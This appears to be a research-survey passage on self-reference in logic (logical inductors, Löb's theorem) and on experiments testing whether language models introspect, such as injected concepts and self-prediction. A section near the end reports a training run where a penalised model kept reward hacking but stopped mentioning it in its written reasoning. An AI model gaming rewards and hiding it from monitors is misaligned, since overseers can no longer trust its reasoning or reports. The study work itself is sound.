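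For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor assigns it a probability below 0.8 on day n. As n grows, this probability approaches 0.8. If it were predictably lower, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it, and if it were predictably higher, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it. The probability therefore settles too close to 0.8 for any trader to exploit the difference. A reflective oracle solves the same problem by randomizing, but a logical inductor can be deterministic because traders cannot predict the tiny errors that remain.

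Logical inductors also learn what they currently believe. If an inductor's probability for a sentence on day n is clearly between 0.6 and 0.7, it gives a probability close to 1 to the claim that its probability for that sentence is in this range. This holds for any sequence of sentences that a program can write out quickly, and the error shrinks as n grows.

An inductor's trust in its future beliefs takes a similar form. Its present probability for a sentence is close to the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. Even if it now assigns a sentence a low probability, its probability for that sentence, conditional on later assigning it a probability above 0.95, is at least about 0.95.

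The inductor's trust in its own future probabilities has an exception for paradoxical sentences. An example is a sentence that is true exactly when the inductor's probability for it tomorrow is below 0.5. If tomorrow's probability is assumed to be 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor gives it a probability close to 0 under that assumption. The theorem on self-trust allows for such cases by replacing the sharp condition "above 0.95" with one that takes effect gradually near the boundary.

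Löb's theorem does not rule out this kind of trust, because it applies to what a theory proves. Say that an inductor believes a sentence if it gives the sentence a probability of at least 0.95. Belief in this sense does not satisfy condition D2, which the usual proof of Löb's theorem needs. An inductor can give 0.95 to both A and "if A then B" but only 0.9 to B, so it can believe the first two without believing B.

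In the limit, an inductor that starts from PA assigns probability 1 to exactly the theorems of PA. By Löb's theorem, it therefore becomes certain of "if P is provable then P" only if PA proves P.

The probabilities the inductor assigns to consistency follow the same pattern. If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to f(n) symbols approaches 1. But if all of PA's theorems are true, the inductor's probability for Con(PA), the claim that no proof of any length reaches a contradiction, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA).

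Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, and most of its guarantees concern the long run and give little assurance about any particular day. It also does not choose actions. It shows how a reasoner can trust its future beliefs, but a full answer to the Löbian obstacle would also have to explain when to trust a successor to act.

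### Whether a rough self-model is enough

An engineer might object that no real agent needs a complete model of itself. A delivery robot should know how far its battery will take it and how long it needs to plan a route, but it does not need to predict its every choice. With limited memory and time, it could not use an exact model of itself anyway. On this view, AIXI's failure to include itself among its hypotheses does not show that real agents have a similar problem, because nobody can build AIXI.

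Some of the evidence supports this objection. The proof that joint AIXI fails relies on an adversary whose actions no program could produce. Meulemans and colleagues also note that a neural network trained on data from interacting agents always returns a prediction. It avoids an endless regress because it never explicitly simulates the agents predicting one another.

Fallenstein and colleagues agree that real agents have limited computing power. But they point out that the contradiction in Matching Pennies arises even when the players have unlimited power, so limited power cannot be its cause. They study ideal agents partly to separate the effects of limited computation from the effects of being part of the environment.

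The machine that does the opposite of what is predicted also defeats rough predictions, because its output depends only on whether the forecast is above or below ½. If the forecast probability of a 1 is 0.45, the machine always outputs 1, so the forecast is off by 0.55. A forecast of 0.499 would still be off by more than 0.5. A rough predictor may even be easier to defeat than a precise one, because an opponent needs less computing power to run it.

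Rough predictions do much better when the world's reaction changes gradually with the prediction. Suppose a traffic service forecasts the share of drivers who will use a bridge, and drivers respond by avoiding it, so that a forecast of p leads a share of 1 − p to use it. The correct forecast is ½. A forecast of 0.45 leads 0.55 of the drivers to use the bridge, an error of only 0.1, and forecasts closer to ½ have smaller errors.

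An agent's predictions therefore only need to remain roughly right after the agent and others have acted on them, so exact self-containment is not a general design requirement. The existence theorems show that ideal agents can have fully consistent predictions, but they don't show that small errors stay small. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation of their agents will lack a grain of truth, and they leave open whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse. Their agents also all consult the same oracle, which makes their predictions consistent in advance, a guarantee that agents from different designers would lack.

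Even a good self-model would leave other problems unsolved. Meulemans and colleagues say that their theory addresses some of the problems Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant surveyed in *Embedded Agency* (2019), but not how an agent can safely change its own goals or how it makes decisions. In practice, prediction is most at risk when a rival can run the agent's code and react sharply to its forecasts. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the forecasts private or by having the agent randomise its choices, as players do in Matching Pennies.

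## Experiments on what trained models know of themselves

Many agents can manage with a rough self-model, so it matters how good a trained system's self-model is. Since 2024 researchers have tested this mainly on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. In several experiments published in 2026, openly available models sometimes detected that a researcher had tampered with their internal activity. But some of the same models also reported tampering when only the prompt was unusual.

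### True statements about oneself

A language model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. Its training text contains many descriptions of AI systems, and developers also train it to answer questions about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that, without inspecting its own architecture, calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its developers trained it to. A model may also draw conclusions about itself from what it has just written, as any other reader could.

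An experiment on self-knowledge therefore has to test knowledge of something that cannot be learned from general knowledge or the visible text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) compares such knowledge to knowing that you are hungry. You know this without watching yourself, while other people have to judge from your face or your words. The paper defines a model as having "strict privileged access" to a quantity if the model can find it from its internal states and someone who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably find it.

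A dispute about sampling temperature shows why a model's self-reports should be compared with an outside observer's judgments. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and high values make the text more eccentric. In 2025 Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues then varied the instructions as well as the temperature. When they asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and when they asked for a "factual" one, it generally reported a low temperature. A different model, given the same prompt and sentence, could judge the temperature just as well. The first model was relying on the style of the text, which was available to both.

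### Concepts planted in a model's activity

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word in the text it processes. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026) does this by comparing the activations for prompts about the concept with those for prompts about nothing in particular. Adding the direction for "cat" to the activations while the model writes makes it bring up cats unprompted.

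In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic used this technique to test introspection. He told several Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their "minds" and would do so on some trials, but the prompt didn't indicate which ones. The models had to say whether they detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 never reported an injection on a trial without one. With the best settings, it detected and named the injected concept on about 20 per cent of trials with an injection.

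Naming the concept is weak evidence by itself. The direction for cats makes the word "cat" more likely, so a model may produce the word without recognising anything about its own state. Lindsey's paper excludes such cases by requiring the model to recognise its state internally before putting it into words. A model's report that it has received an injection is harder to explain in this way, because the direction for cats has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an argument that detection is therefore the strongest existing test of whether a model's reports depend on recognising its own state.

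Outsiders cannot alter the activations of Claude models, so later groups used models whose weights anyone can download. The main model in *Latent Introspection* was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which the experimenters did not train for the task. They shifted its activations while it processed earlier text and stopped the shift before it wrote its answer. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that the experimenters behind *Latent Introspection* found signs of detection in the model's activations that its final layers suppressed. A model that answers "no" when asked about the shift may therefore still carry a trace of it.

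In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but could not identify the injected concept. They also considered whether the models were reacting to their input text. A model steered towards cats predicts text about cats, so an ordinary question from the experimenter may be unexpected. The model could then infer that something was wrong without direct access to the injection.

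Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a further problem with the design. On injection trials, someone has tampered with the model's activations and the model is in an unusual state. On the other trials, neither is true, so correct answers cannot show which of the two facts the model has detected. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and wants to relate everything to it. This can put the model in an unusual state without anyone tampering with its activations.

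When the only answers allowed were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detecting some real injections and rarely reporting one on a normal trial. But they also classified gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then allowed a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama's accuracy was near chance, and it was biased towards reporting an injection, while Qwen strongly favoured the answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two answers and also failed with three.

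This is good evidence that these models do not detect tampering as such, but weaker evidence that they cannot introspect at all. A model in the gaslight condition may really be in an unusual state and be mistaken only about where that state came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing their source. They also think developers could probably train models to tell the two interventions apart.

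Training has already improved detection. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models much smaller than Claude, giving them a short period of extra training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the best of these models detected up to 95.5 per cent of injections, with no false alarms, and named 71.2 per cent of concepts that were absent from the extra training, so it had learned something more general than a list of concepts. Singh and colleagues set such results aside because fine-tuning may give a model a special mechanism for the task, which would not show that language models have this ability in general.

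The open models in these experiments and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, so their failures may not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026. Detection rates are also hard to compare between studies, because Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and injection strength that each model detected best, and small changes in prompt wording also affected the results. Taken at face value, their detection rates would make Llama-3.1-70B substantially better at introspection than the Claude model Lindsey tested.

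### Labels computed from a model's own activations

In other experiments, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model example sentences with labels computed from its own activations, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. To compute one set of labels, they trained a simple classifier on the activations to separate acceptable actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her, from unacceptable ones, such as telling her that you hate her. For another set, they found the main directions in which the activations varied and divided the sentences into two groups along each direction.

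The model did considerably better than chance, but it may have been responding to the meaning of the sentences. Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels at random before training the classifier, so that the new labels still depended on the model's activations but no longer on morality. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy then fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. For the labels based on variation, they trained a classifier on only the model's input layer, which represents each word without its context. This classifier matched or beat the model's own predictions.

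Singh and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), which tested conflicts between what a model has learned and what its prompt claims. For example, the model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the strength of each belief from the model's activations, sorted the measurements into three levels, and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only two names from each prompt, "France" and "Rome" in this example.

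| Model | Belief | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | learned (Paris) | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B | from the prompt (Rome) | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 27B | learned (Paris) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | from the prompt (Rome) | 42% | 50% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier detects how common the names are, since models recall facts about common names better. Because the classifier succeeds, the language models' success is no evidence of privileged access, though they may not have used the same shortcut. The test with shuffled labels is less decisive, because a model might have access to its activations and still be unable to learn an arbitrary pattern in them from a list of examples.

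Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their own activations. But their models did this by writing new sentences, and writing about kindness produces activations associated with kindness whether or not the model has any access to them. Aoki and colleagues ruled out this explanation by making a model repeat one fixed sentence 50 times while trying to raise a score. A classifier computed the score from the model's activations, judging, for example, how positive the sentence was. The model saw its score after every repetition but was not told what the score measured.

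Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models on about 250 sentences from each of three collections. Each model repeated each sentence under three conditions: higher scores for more positive activations, higher scores for less positive activations, and random scores. At the middle layer, the activations became more positive under all three conditions, including random scoring, which shows that the change was not due to control. Some differences between the conditions were statistically significant, but they were small and varied across models and collections. The models may still have access to states that they cannot control, or they may need more than 50 scores to discover the hidden rule.

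### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

In the earliest of these designs, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second letter of its answer to a given prompt would be. They then trained a second model on the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. If self-prediction relied only on patterns in that behaviour, the second model should have done as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was more accurate, which suggests that it used information its behaviour did not reveal. It had this advantage only on simple tasks.

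Binder and colleagues acknowledged that even a clear advantage may arise simply because the first model computes its answer to the prompt internally and then gives the second letter. It has privileged access in the sense that the other model is a different network and cannot run this calculation. But the first model does not need a description of itself to run it, just as a calculator does not need a description of its circuits to add two numbers. Kleene's self-simulating programs, by contrast, predict themselves by running a description of their own code.

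Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe habits that nobody has described to them. They fine-tuned models on examples of particular behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two options, without calling it risky. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks. This can't have come from general descriptions of AI systems, because the habit was new. But anyone who read the training examples could have given the same description. The fine-tuning may also have strengthened a general association with risk that affected both the model's choices and its words, without the model examining its choices.

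Plunkett and colleagues (2025) used habits that are harder to guess, training models to give randomly chosen weights to different features of a decision. A model choosing between flats might be trained to give light three times as much weight as rent. The models reported these weights accurately, and the experiments had strong controls against the models working them out from the prompt. Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them.

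Song and colleagues found no such advantage for knowledge of language. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and it can also be asked whether the sentence is grammatical. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the answers did not, and concludes that the overall evidence for privileged access is mixed. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* adds that some of the models that failed to introspect about language were fairly small.

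### Networks trained to predict their own activations

In *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, Premakumar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to classify images or text and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. The training penalised errors in both tasks.

The networks became simpler. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fell within a narrower range, and a mathematical measure of the networks' complexity decreased. Both effects were stronger when the training put more emphasis on self-prediction. A network can reduce its errors in predicting itself by making better predictions or by making its activations easier to predict. Activations that never changed would be perfectly predictable but useless for classification. The penalty for classification errors prevents this extreme, but a milder form of the same change would explain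 the results.

Accurate self-prediction is therefore an unreliable measure of self-knowledge when training can change what is being predicted. A network with a poor self-model may predict itself better than one with a good self-model if its activations are simpler. A fairer comparison would measure how much better each network predicts itself than an outside predictor does, because simpler activations are also easier for the outsider to predict.

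### Written reasoning and actual behaviour

Many language models now write out their reasoning before giving an answer, but experiments since 2023 have shown that this reasoning can leave out important causes of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which the correct answer to every multiple-choice example in the prompt came first, and the models became biased towards the first answer. In other experiments, researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned this in only a minority of cases.

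Training can widen this gap. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened at Google when training penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The penalty was aimed at "reward hacking", which means using shortcuts to get a high training score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent, but features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

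If those features are a good guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less often. Google's analysis covers one small training run that was not part of any production model, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how large it would be elsewhere.

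The model may have kept whatever access it had to its own shortcuts but stopped writing about them. In *Latent Introspection*, the final layers of the Qwen model suppressed signs of an injection, which may have had a similar effect. Whether a self-report is accurate therefore doesn't show whether a model has access to its states. Training a model to say the right things about itself can change its words without changing its self-model or its behaviour.

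### Privileged access and exact self-description

Introspection in these experiments is very different from self-description in logic. Peano arithmetic describes its own proofs exactly, but it has no privileged access to them, because anyone who knows its axioms can check the proofs just as well. A language model that detected every injected concept would have privileged access, but it might be unable to state any exact law about its own computation.

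The results therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems. Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove, and a model that detects 95.5 per cent of injections has not proved anything about itself. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program can both run a given language model and print all the model's weights, whether or not the model can answer questions about them.

The experiments measure how much access a model has, which varies with the model, the task and the training. Models may also differ more sharply in how they produce their reports. Singh and colleagues compare them with reflective programs, such as those in 3-Lisp, which can obtain descriptions of the values in their memory as well as use them. Every language model uses its activations, but it is unclear whether any model also represents facts about them.

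Accuracy alone cannot answer this. A simple rule that reports tampering whenever the activations exceed a certain size might detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's state. Zhang and colleagues, who credit current models with only "quasi-introspection", require a system that can simulate its own operation, which none of these tests measures. Researchers would have to trace how a model produces its report. They can record every activation in a model, which nobody can do for a human brain. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* begins this work by identifying parts of a model that carry evidence of an injection and later parts that act as gates. Researchers have not yet shown whether these parts represent the model's state or only react to it.
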